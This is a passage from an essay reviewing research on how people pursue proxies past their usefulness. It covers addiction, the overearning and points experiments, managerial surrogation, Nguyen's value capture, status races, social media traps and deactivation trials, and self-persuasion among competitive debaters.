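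This objection is serious because John and colleagues say that their account works whether the goal is fitness, utility or wellbeing. It may work for each separately, but whether an addiction counts as a failure depends on which goal is used. A contented lifelong smoker who dies at 75, long after raising her children, may have lost little fitness or, by her own account, little wellbeing. John and colleagues assume that an addict's behaviour can conflict with the addict's goals, and acknowledge that economists in Becker's tradition would deny it. Their account therefore explains how people could fail by their own values, but other evidence is needed to show that they do.

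Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, similarly argues that whether any proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly one views the system. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, accept that addiction is a proxy failure but ask why it isn't more common. They answer that people have many goals, each a rough proxy for fitness, and that balancing these goals works better than pursuing any one alone. They see addiction as getting stuck on one goal. The rats that chose sweet water or company fit this idea, as do the soldiers who came home to families and jobs, but in both cases the available alternatives changed, which could explain the behavior without any appeal to balance.

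### Most users and the strongest drugs

Optimists can point out that even though drugs act directly on the brain's reward circuitry, most people who try alcohol, cocaine or cannabis never become dependent, and most who do recover. Pessimists can point out that drugs do more harm as they get stronger. People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years with little sign of addiction. Purified cocaine is much more dangerous, and crack, which reaches the brain within seconds, is more dangerous still. In the United States, deaths from drug overdoses rose from about 17,000 in 1999 to about 108,000 in 2022, largely because dealers switched to fentanyl, an opioid roughly 50 times as potent as heroin. Deaths have fallen since but remain far above their 1990s level.

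The overdose figures, however, are poor evidence about values. Fentanyl kills because a tiny error in the dose stops a person's breathing, and many of its victims didn't know they were taking it. A switch to fentanyl would therefore cause more deaths even in a population whose desires hadn't changed. The series from coca leaf to crack is better evidence, since the same molecule becomes harder to resist in forms that deliver it to the brain faster. That is roughly what the pessimists would predict from optimizing a proxy more effectively. The process was also adversarial, because people who profit from addiction found and sold the stronger versions.

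The strength of a drug's reward doesn't fully explain how long people stay addicted, though. In the American survey, half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered within five years, while it took 26 years for half of dependent smokers to recover. Cocaine is expensive and illegal, and it can ruin a person's finances or marriage within months. Most smokers can work, marry and bring up children for decades before they become ill. People seem to recover sooner from addiction to the drug that quickly damages other things they care about. If reward circuitry alone controlled their behaviour, we might expect them to stay addicted to the more intense drug for longer.

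## Points, money and step counts

Points, chocolates and step counts don't act directly on the brain's reward circuitry as drugs do, so if people pursue them past the point of usefulness, a direct chemical effect can't be the reason. Psychologists can also create such cases in experiments. They decide what a token can be exchanged for, remove every other reason to want it, and see whether people keep collecting it after it stops being useful. These experiments are probably the closest researchers have come to observing people Goodhart their own values.

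### Chocolates that nobody could take home

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) notes that American output per hour rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 2012, but the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. These figures alone don't show that anyone works too much, since people may be saving for retirement, providing for their children, or enjoying their jobs.

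Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago and three colleagues tried to remove such reasons in experiments published in 2013 as *Overearning*. Participants listened to pleasant piano music, which they could interrupt by pressing a key to hear a brief, unpleasant noise like the sawing of wood. The music stood for leisure and the noise for work. "High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 noises, while "low earners" needed 120. Participants knew from the start that in a second phase they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked but had to leave the rest behind. According to *You really shouldn't spend so much time working*, a Chuniversiteit blog post about the research, they also knew that their only task was to make themselves as happy as possible.

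High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while low earners earned 2.5. The researchers also described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. They said about four, close to what the high earners ate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

The listening totals work out to about 214 noises for high earners, when 86 would have earned everything they ate, and about 300 for low earners. If everyone had aimed for four chocolates, high earners would have stopped after 80 noises and low earners after 480. Hsee and his colleagues call the behaviour mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired instead of until they have enough.

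The surplus chocolates did no harm, so the only downside was the extra noise. In a second study the surplus was harmful. Participants earned jokes, and the computer fit all the jokes they earned into three minutes, so each extra joke left less time for the others. The best number averaged 6.6, or about 27 seconds per joke. Participants earned 11.3, or about 16 seconds per joke. Another group, asked beforehand to think about how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier.

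This second study is the better evidence that people failed by their own values. The happier group named their own number without being told the best one, and came close to it. The others had therefore probably overshot a target they would have chosen if asked.

In a third study, participants earned a chocolate for only ten noises. When they reached twelve chocolates, some saw a message that they could earn no more, and others saw that they could carry on. According to Chuniversiteit, both groups ate about seven chocolates on average, but people without a limit earned about 15 and those with one earned about nine. The people with the limit rated themselves happier.

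People who had reached the limit could still listen to the noise, but their group as a whole listened to less of it than the group without a limit, which suggests that participants weren't pressing the key just because they were bored. Someone who doesn't know how hungry she will be might sensibly earn a few spare chocolates, but that could explain one or two left over, hardly six.

Mindless accumulation is an odd kind of Goodhart failure because nobody was maximizing anything. A participant who keeps earning chocolates until she is tired has failed to check whether the next one is worth having, but she isn't trying to get the largest possible pile. The experiments support the claim that people lose sight of what a measure is for. They are poor evidence about an agent that searches hard for the highest score.

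### Points that buy ice cream

Overearners worked for something they could eat. Ten years earlier, in *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee and three colleagues had studied tokens with no value of their own. They call such a token a medium. People receive it as the immediate reward for their effort and then exchange it for something they want.

In one experiment described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, some students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task for vanilla. Other students chose between six minutes of work for 60 points and seven minutes for 100 points. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla but needed 100 for pistachio. The points had no other use, so each task led to the same ice cream as before, yet more than half of these students chose the longer task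 for pistachio. The points seem to have changed the choice of at least one student in four.

Hsee argues that a medium can create an illusion of advantage, in this case because 100 is more than 60. A medium can also make an uncertain reward look certain, as when a job guarantees a number of points but not what they will buy. And it can hide diminishing returns, so that a traveller who doubles her air miles may feel twice as well rewarded even if she hardly wants the second free flight.

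A more charitable reading is that the students may have taken the fact that pistachio required more points as a sign that it was the better ice cream, since more expensive things are often better. In that case, they drew a doubtful conclusion about ice cream but didn't care about points for their own sake. However, most students already know whether they like pistachio, so the number of points required should have given them little new information.

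People respond to scores even when they can't exchange them for anything. Tu and Hsee (2018) report in *Hedonomics*, a review of research on happiness, that video game players are happier and more eager to continue if their score accelerates, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, than if it climbs steadily, as in 100, 200, 300, 400. This holds even when the score earns nothing, and although the accelerating score is lower at each of those steps. The players play for enjoyment, and the meaningless score gives them more of it, so they aren't failing by their own values.

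### Managers who confuse the measure with the aim

Companies rely on measures, as people rely on points, because the real aim is hard to see from day to day. One risk is what accounting researchers call surrogation, which *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) defines as acting as though a measure were the strategic aim it stands for.

A hotel chain that wants loyal guests might track its score on a satisfaction survey. A manager whose bonus depends on the score has a selfish reason to raise it, for instance by sending the survey only to guests who got a free upgrade. This may damage the hotel, but it doesn't show that the manager is confused about anything. A manager who surrogates, by contrast, thinks a higher score is the same thing as greater loyalty.

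In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people are most prone to surrogation when their pay depends on a single measure of a strategy, and less prone when it depends on several. A later paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), found that people surrogate less when they choose the strategy themselves. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference. The paper describes taking part in the choice as necessary and sufficient for reducing surrogation. "Necessary" can only be meant in comparison with deliberation, since the earlier experiments had found that using several measures also reduces surrogation.

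*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports brain scans of people processing phrases about measures and strategies. Their brains processed the measures more like concrete words and the strategies more like abstract ones. People with more brain activity and slower responses surrogated less, meaning they were less likely to treat a measure as if it were the strategy itself. The researchers infer that thinking harder protects people from this, but careful people may both take longer to respond and surrogate less.

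Thinking ahead helped Hsee's joke earners, but deliberation did nothing for Choi's participants, which is puzzling if thinking harder is what protects people. The reason may be that the answer to Hsee's question was a number, so people began work with a target of their own. Choosing a strategy also leaves a person with something like a target, but deliberating about someone else's strategy doesn't. This is a guess, since the two sets of experiments differed in many other ways.

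### Steps before opera

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, applies a similar idea to private life. A relative of his took a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits to count their steps. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners with them. But John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily total. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was just clearer than the value of an opera or a dinner with friends, which they had no device to measure.

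Nguyen calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. Her surroundings, often an institution, present her with a simplified version of those values, typically a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of life, without her adapting it to herself.

The word "dominate" excludes much ordinary behaviour. Someone who feels stiff and clumsy after years at a laptop might aim for a daily number of steps because "feel better in my body" is hard to act on. If she asks herself after a few months whether she does feel better, and changes the target if she doesn't, she is only using a proxy. Nguyen thinks that many cases of capture begin this way. He has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten about that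 goal.

He also distinguishes two kinds of capture. In application capture, a person's stated values stay the same, but she uses a number to apply them. An academic may still say she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count. This is a fairly clear failure by her own values, because she still professes them. In wholesale capture, the values themselves change, and the academic would now say that citations are her goal.

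Wholesale capture is much harder to judge. Nguyen points out that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic. She doesn't act against her judgement or break her resolutions, and she may feel no regret, so most of the usual signs of failure are missing. Nadia's ambition could be an example.

Nguyen, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, argues that people can test a value by living under it for a while. Boredom and dread are signs that the value fits badly, and interest and enjoyment that it fits well. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and his climbing days filled with exhaustion and dread. He then began looking for elegant climbs, which he tried to do with as much delicacy and control as he could, and he came home feeling restored. On this view, value capture harms people, even those who chose the metric freely, because they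 stop making such adjustments.

The test is useful, but it doesn't settle the case of John and Shelley, because the story comes from the relative whose evenings they spoiled. They might say that walking around European cities all day was exactly the holiday they wanted, and that she was the one who cared too much about opera.

Nguyen gives several reasons why people defer to numbers even when nobody pays them to. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe what is easy to take in, and even trust a claim more when its font is more legible. Numbers are familiar and easy to take in. They also make a decision easy to defend, because a stranger can understand "I'm two thousand steps short" at once but might need a long explanation of why someone would rather wander about on her own. Numbers are also a relief, because they bring some of the clarity of games into the rest of life.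 Games are restful partly because players always know their goal and how well they are doing, and a step count gives a walker some of the same certainty.

Measures this clear leave out information, which Nguyen illustrates with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile river valley than in a desert. Only local people could judge what counted as a hide, so a distant government could not administer it. Acres suited governments better because an acre is the same size everywhere, but a family can't tell from the number of acres whether it will go hungry. Nguyen thinks institutional metrics are generally like acres. They have to mean the same thing in every place and to every official, so they leave out whatever is peculiar to one person's life.

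### Avoiding the bathroom scale

Nguyen's explanation is mostly about what people find persuasive. *Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay by Duncan Sabien, proposes a mechanism that works below the level of reasoning. (The Imperius is a mind-control curse in Harry Potter.) The essay grew out of a class Sabien taught around 2017 at workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills.

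The brain learns to value whatever reliably comes before a reward, such as a light that comes on before a monkey gets juice. Sabien thinks tiny bursts of pleasure and discomfort train people's brains this way all day. Reinforcement is also much stronger when it comes quickly, so a fleeting feeling right after an action may shape a habit more than a large benefit weeks later. Since these small rewards only track proxies for what a person wants, some of the habits will be bad.

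In Sabien's example, a man who wants to lose weight decides to weigh himself every day. High numbers hurt, and after a while even glancing at the scale brings a small twinge, so he learns not to look. Eventually he stops noticing the scale, often without realizing it. John and Shelley paid too much attention to a number and this man pays too little, but in both cases an immediate feeling has more influence than a distant aim.

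The essay offers no experiments on people, and Sabien describes its status as "mixed/speculative". Sabien admits that the claim about speed isn't literally true. If it were, the click that a dog trainer uses as a reward would reinforce the dog's last blink before the sound, and the dog would never learn to roll over. Sabien also makes a rough calculation that someone who is 70% confident in each of the essay's four claims, multiplies those probabilities and halves the result out of scepticism should still give the essay a 12% chance of being right. But this treats the claims as independent, and the halving is arbitrary.

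One commenter thought the conclusion too pessimistic. People function pretty well, the commenter argued, so perhaps most of their proxies are fine, and a rough ratio of useful to useless proxies would help. Someone replied that evolution leaves little margin for error, so brains that were barely adequate for the ancestral environment might do badly after only a modest change in their surroundings. Neither offered a count. The commenter was right to ask about the ratio, and the question applies to all this evidence, because a list of failed proxies can't show how often proxies fail.

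### Giving up a metric

The experiments are better on this point, since they compare groups of people, but their stakes are tiny. An overearner loses a few minutes of piano music, and a student who switches to pistachio works for one extra minute. People who don't bother to think about six chocolates may think harder about a career. But a career consists of many small decisions about whether to do a little more, and the joke study suggests that people often don't ask how much they want until someone prompts them.

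Hsee says only that people may accumulate money in the same way, and hopes that others will test the idea in the field. People can save extra money, give it away, or spend it on something they haven't thought of yet, whereas the chocolates had to stay in the laboratory. Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning*, a consultancy's blog post, argues that the study is far too narrow to support general conclusions about overwork. That is a fair criticism of the newspaper coverage but less fair to the experiments, which were narrow on purpose because they had to remove the good reasons for earning more to show that people will do it without them.

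A bigger problem is that there appears to be no published direct replication of the overearning experiments. Some of the participants were students. The 2003 paper on points includes three more studies with similar results, but the same team ran them all. Both papers were published before psychologists routinely registered their plans in advance, a practice that makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked. Until other laboratories repeat these experiments, the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact averages.

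It also matters how often people give up a metric once they see what they lose by following it. Nguyen stopped chasing climbing grades, and in his work he stopped chasing journal rankings. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his book of the same name, describes how he came to assume as a young philosopher that success meant publishing in highly ranked journals. Nobody had told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked as if they mattered. After about ten years, he was so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession. He then stopped following the rankings and wrote about what made him curious.

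Anecdotes like these don't show how common capture is, because people who drop a metric after a week, or who never notice the problem, don't tell such stories. The anecdotes do suggest that capture can last a long time, even in someone whose job is to think about values.

In *The Score* (January 2026), Nguyen also compares institutions with games. People playing a board game may try as hard as they can to collect sheep, then stop wanting sheep when the game ends. Nguyen calls this striving play, in which a person temporarily takes on the desire to win because the struggle is worth having. It shows that people can pursue a crude target with all their effort without adopting it as a lasting value. He thinks this is possible because players control the score. They chose the game, its points mean nothing outside it, and they can stop playing if it bores them.

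An employee can't do that with a performance target, because she could lose her job if she ignores it. 99% Invisible reports that Nguyen recommends some ironic distance where quitting is impossible. For example, a writer can remember that she wants subscribers in order to reach people, and be willing to lose some of them to say what she wants. Even after years of work on the subject, Nguyen still catches himself wanting to cut his child's screen time, although he knows that the same minutes could go on mindless videos or on building something intricate in Minecraft. According to Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, Nguyen says near the end of the book that it is incredibly hard to stop playing somebody else's game, and that he has no great answer.

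How hard it is to ignore a metric depends partly on who else uses it. John and Shelley could have taken off their Fitbits before dinner, and nobody else would have cared about the missing steps. If a philosopher ignores journal rankings, colleagues and employers still look at them.

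## Status competition and social media

Journal rankings are hard for an individual philosopher to ignore because they affect her standing with other philosophers. Status consists of the respect and admiration other people give someone, and it is largely comparative, since a person whom others admire no more than anyone else has little of it.

### Wanting to be looked up to

Status might be a proxy for friends, security and interesting work, which high standing tends to bring. Someone could pursue it for the sake of those things and lose them in the process. But people may also want status for itself. In a 2015 review of psychological research, Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland concluded that the desire for status is a basic human motive, distinct from the desires for money, power and companionship.

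Research on platinum credit cards suggests that people want status at least partly for the self-esteem it brings. Leonardo Bursztyn and four colleagues worked with an Indonesian bank that sold the cards to well-off customers. About 21% of customers offered the platinum card wanted it, compared with 14% of those offered a plain card with the same benefits. In follow-up experiments, people wanted status goods less after a task that raised their self-esteem. The team called this result only suggestive, but if self-esteem can replace a platinum card, some buyers probably wanted the card to feel good about themselves.

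Someone who wants rank for its own sake isn't using it as a proxy, so it can't fail as one. She may still give up things she values more to get it.

### A race that leaves everyone in place

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional if their value to the owner depends on how they compare with what others have. Rank is the purest example, because one person can move up only if another moves down.

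Suppose Nadia, the engineer who wanted to run her department, was one of ten equally good candidates, and the job was worth 100 to each of them. If all ten work normal hours, each has a one in ten chance, worth 10. A candidate who works every evening loses 4 in sleep and friendships but is twice as likely to get the job as a rival who goes home. If only Nadia does this, her chance rises to 2 in 11, worth about 18, so she gains 8 and loses 4. The others can work this out too, and once all ten stay late, each has a one in ten chance again and is 4 worse off. Nadia can't solve this by going home, because her chance would drop to 1 in 19, worth about 5, while staying late leaves her with 6.

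Surveys suggest that many people care about their position relative to others even when it costs them money. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Far fewer would accept less holiday time in order to have more than other people. If that is how people generally feel, competition will push them to work more and rest less than they would like, as the economist Robert Frank has long argued.

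Erzo Luttmer (2005) matched surveys of about 10,000 Americans to local earnings. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in one's own. If the two effects were exactly equal, raising everyone's pay in a district by the same amount would make nobody there happier. Rich districts differ from poor ones in other ways, though, so Norway offers a cleaner comparison, because in 2001 it became easy to look up anyone's income there online. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) estimated that this widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29%, although it did not change anyone's income.

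People can also buy status goods that they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American consumers about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. Of those who had bought such brands for themselves, 44% would have preferred a world without any of them, as would 69% of those who owned none. These answers were also hypothetical, but the same economists used real money when they asked the question about social media.

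### What students would pay for everyone to leave

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) defines a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, though they would prefer that it did not exist. To test for one, the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money it would take for them to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that some would later receive an offer of a random amount, but only if their answers implied they would accept it. Students therefore had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

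Next, the researchers asked the student the same question, but told her to assume they would also ask the other participants at her university to leave. Finally, they asked what she would pay, or need to be paid, for all of them, including her, to deactivate. They promised to carry this out if two-thirds of a university's students signed up.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
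| Average payment a user wants to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| The same, if other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount a user would pay for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |
| Users who would rather have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

The average user is $24 worse off when everyone on campus, herself included, uses TikTok than she would be if nobody did. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, so it is sensible for her to stay on an app that she would pay to get rid of. Among users who wished the platform away, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

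There are reasons to be cautious about the dollar figures. When the economists asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, so some of the 60% may have wanted only a month's break. Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. On average, they gave it about a 45% chance for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. Some students may simply disapprove of how their classmates spend their time. The team tried to rule this out by asking about map apps, and only 5% of people preferred a world without them, but this is a weak test because few people disapprove of using maps. Several of the economists have founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to spend time away from social media together.

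### Leaving alone

Other experiments have tested what happens when one person leaves and their friends stay. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) that this freed about an hour a day, which users spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. These users knew less about the news, but their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook's mobile app about a fifth less than the comparison group. They also asked for slightly less money to deactivate again, which suggests that they had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook.

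The effect was even smaller in two larger experiments before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten of them, with 1,491 participants in total, and found that cutting down reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.25 standard deviations. But small trials are more likely to overestimate the effect, and people who give something up for an experiment may expect to feel better.

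Telling people to use social media less does little. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments at Carleton University in Canada with more than 870 young adults. The researchers asked some of them to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Most went over the limit, and their mental health did not improve. In the three experiments with the 30-minute limit, people who had averaged nearly three hours a day cut back by only 12 to 29 minutes.

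None of these trials can show what would happen if everyone quit. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) points out that a teenager who quits for a study still lives among friends who organize their social lives online, so social media could still do large harm to the whole group even if quitting helps her only a little. The closest evidence on whole groups comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. That is about as large as the benefit to individuals who quit in 2018, so it gives no sign of a much bigger group effect. But Facebook was simpler then, and students had used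 it for at most a few years.

### Time that people would rather not have spent

A student who stays on Instagram for fear of missing out is doing what she thinks best, but someone who means to look at it for ten minutes and stays for an hour may not be. In a 2020 experiment, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how much phone use is of this second kind. They recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) gives an updated account of the experiment.

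Some participants could use the app to set daily limits on their own use, starting the next day. Someone who always did what she had planned would have no use for such a limit. The limits were optional, but 89% of those who could set one did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

Another group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped they still used their apps 12 minutes a day less than the others. So using less now makes it easier to use less later, and using more now presumably makes it harder. The economists used both results in a model of how people choose, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day.

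The model attributed less than ten minutes of use a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The 31% estimate depends on the model and on what the economists counted as social media, which included YouTube and web browsers but not TikTok. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and guided them through setting their limits. People can overuse the apps and still get a lot out of them. The economists estimated the loss from self-control problems at only $4.62 per person over three weeks.

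### One person's failure and a group's

Allcott's participants Goodharted their own values, while Bursztyn's students were caught in a collective trap. A person who scrolls past the limit she would have chosen has failed by her own values, and a tool that restricts only her can help. A student in a trap doesn't need that tool because she can already delete the app. She keeps it because she is better off with it while her friends are still on it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that such a trap can arise among perfectly rational people with no lack of self-control. The group ends up with a result that most of its members reject, though no member has mistaken a proxy for what she cares about.

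One person can have both problems. The estimate of 31% holds everyone else's use fixed, so people might gladly give up some of the remaining 69% if their friends did too. Allcott and colleagues add that the problems may reinforce each other, since one person's overuse makes it harder for others to stay away.

Nadia's late nights could likewise be either kind of failure. If she would have gone home at six if her rivals had agreed to do the same, she was in a race. If nobody was competing with her and she still stayed until nine, wishing she hadn't, the failure was her own.

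### What limits the damage

Most people use social media for two or three hours a day and still work, study and see their friends, partly because they can leave a platform. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Many had moved to Instagram and TikTok, however, so they were still using social media.

Other relationships help too, because they give people other standards to compare themselves with. Luttmer found that having richer neighbours mattered more to people who often socialized with their neighbours, but not to those who mostly saw friends from elsewhere.

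Leaving a trap usually takes coordination, which is hard to arrange. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using the restricted platforms three months after the ban began, some through fake or borrowed accounts. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that account ownership did fall, from 52% to 42%. A child who obeyed the ban was in much the same position as a student who quits TikTok while classmates stay on it. An American pledge called Wait Until 8th avoids this problem. Parents promise not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, and the promise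 takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed.

Boredom would normally limit scrolling, as it limits most pastimes, but platforms use infinite scroll and autoplay to remove the points at which a person might stop. Companies keep refining such features by testing different versions on their users. They can also gain by making it worse to stay off a platform, as when TikTok hides comments from people without an account. These practices are examples of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

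Allcott and colleagues distinguish app features that people would happily plan to spend more time on from features that they would want to restrict in advance. Both increase the time people spend, so a company that judges its features by time spent will keep both. Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked posts by how likely users were to react to them, showed people more angry and partisan posts than a chronological feed did. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked.

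## Arguing oneself into a belief

Rationalization is the search for good reasons to do or believe what one already wants to. It can defeat nearly every test of whether a person has failed by her own values, because it changes the judgement those tests rely on. A user who scrolls past the limit she set for herself can see that she has done so, but if she talks herself out of the limit, by the end of the evening she no longer thinks she has gone wrong. She hasn't acted against the judgement she now holds, she has no regrets, and if someone asks her to think it over, she approves.

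Nadia, the engineer who lost her friends while pursuing a promotion, could have rationalized in at least three ways. She might have persuaded herself that her friends hardly noticed the missed dinners, which would be a factual mistake. She might have left their messages unread so she could go on thinking of herself as a good friend, which would be an excuse that left her values unchanged. Or she might have decided that friendship never mattered much to her, in which case her values would have changed. Any of these would spare her the regret, but they have different consequences for Turner's claim that a reflective person foresees and avoids changes that would damage what she cares about.

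### Speakers who don't choose their side

Competitive debating is useful for studying self-persuasion because speakers don't pick their positions. Organisers announce a motion, randomly assign each team to argue for or against it, and give them fifteen minutes to prepare without research. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021. The debaters knew their sides were assigned at random, so they had no reason to treat the assignment as evidence about who was right.

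The economists questioned the debaters at the start of the tournament, after the preparation for each debate, and again after the hour-long debate. For each motion they chose claims that would help one side if true, and asked how likely each one was. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the passport-free Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. The economists also asked how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which measures how strong a speaker thinks the case is, separately from how good she thinks she is at arguing it. Accurate answers to both kinds of question improved a debater's chance of a cash prize. Each debater also divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the motion.

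| Average gap between the two sides | Just before the debate | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of facts that help one's own side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that one's own side wins in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation to a charity that fits one's own side (nine-step scale) | 0.10 of a step | 0.20 of a step |

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same average answers about the facts. After fifteen minutes of preparation, their averages differed by 7 points. Both sides moved by similar amounts, so a typical speaker shifted by only three or four points, which is too little to say that debaters came to believe whatever they had to argue. The gaps in beliefs and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory experiments had found.

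The effect was small but hard to remove, and it stayed roughly the same size after an hour of hearing the other side. The economists measured confidence after the debate only at the two online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points beforehand and barely grew. The debaters had been listening, since the number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. On the second day of the online tournaments, after at least one unrelated debate, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debate. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts, but just as much confidence in their side's case. The judges, mostly experienced debaters, predicted the effect fairly well, so people in debating have this bias despite knowing about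 it.

Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to the way people look for arguments. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. That imbalance accounted for about 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. A speaker who spends fifteen minutes looking for reasons on one side will find more there, and she doesn't allow enough for having searched mainly on that side. Her shift in belief may help her persuade others, since debaters whose opinions happened to fit their side from the start scored slightly higher with the judges, though the evidence for this is weak.

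The donations are the closest of the three measures to what people value, and they moved least. Before the debate, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Debaters' own politics shifted donations much more, by 0.38 of a step. The comparison is imperfect because the donation question came last, and debaters at the online tournaments may have rushed it. At the two tournaments held in person, the gap was 0.28 of a step. Still, much more of the evidence is about what debaters thought was true or persuasive than about what they cared about.

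If self-persuasion mostly produces errors of fact, Turner's claim still holds, but it is less reassuring. A father who has often argued for strict schools may overestimate how much good one is doing his son while loving him as much as ever. His values are intact, so reflecting on them won't reveal a problem. Evidence about his son could correct him, but the debaters' experience suggests that hearing the opposing arguments may not be enough. Debaters also switch sides several times in a weekend, which people who have to defend the same policy for years, among colleagues who all defend it too, don't get to do.

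### The dissonance experiments

An older theory, proposed by the psychologist Leon Festinger in 1957, explains self-persuasion by discomfort. It holds that inconsistent thoughts produce an unpleasant state, cognitive dissonance, which people try to relieve. Someone who has acted against her opinion can't undo the act, so she changes the opinion. In the standard test, a researcher asks students to write an essay supporting something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researcher reminds some students that they are free to refuse and simply tells others to write it. The theory predicts that students who feel they chose to write the essay will change their minds more, because they can't blame the researcher.

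Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had only ten students in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In the new experiment, the views of people who had more choice about writing the essay did not differ significantly from those of people who had less. But people who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote a neutral essay.

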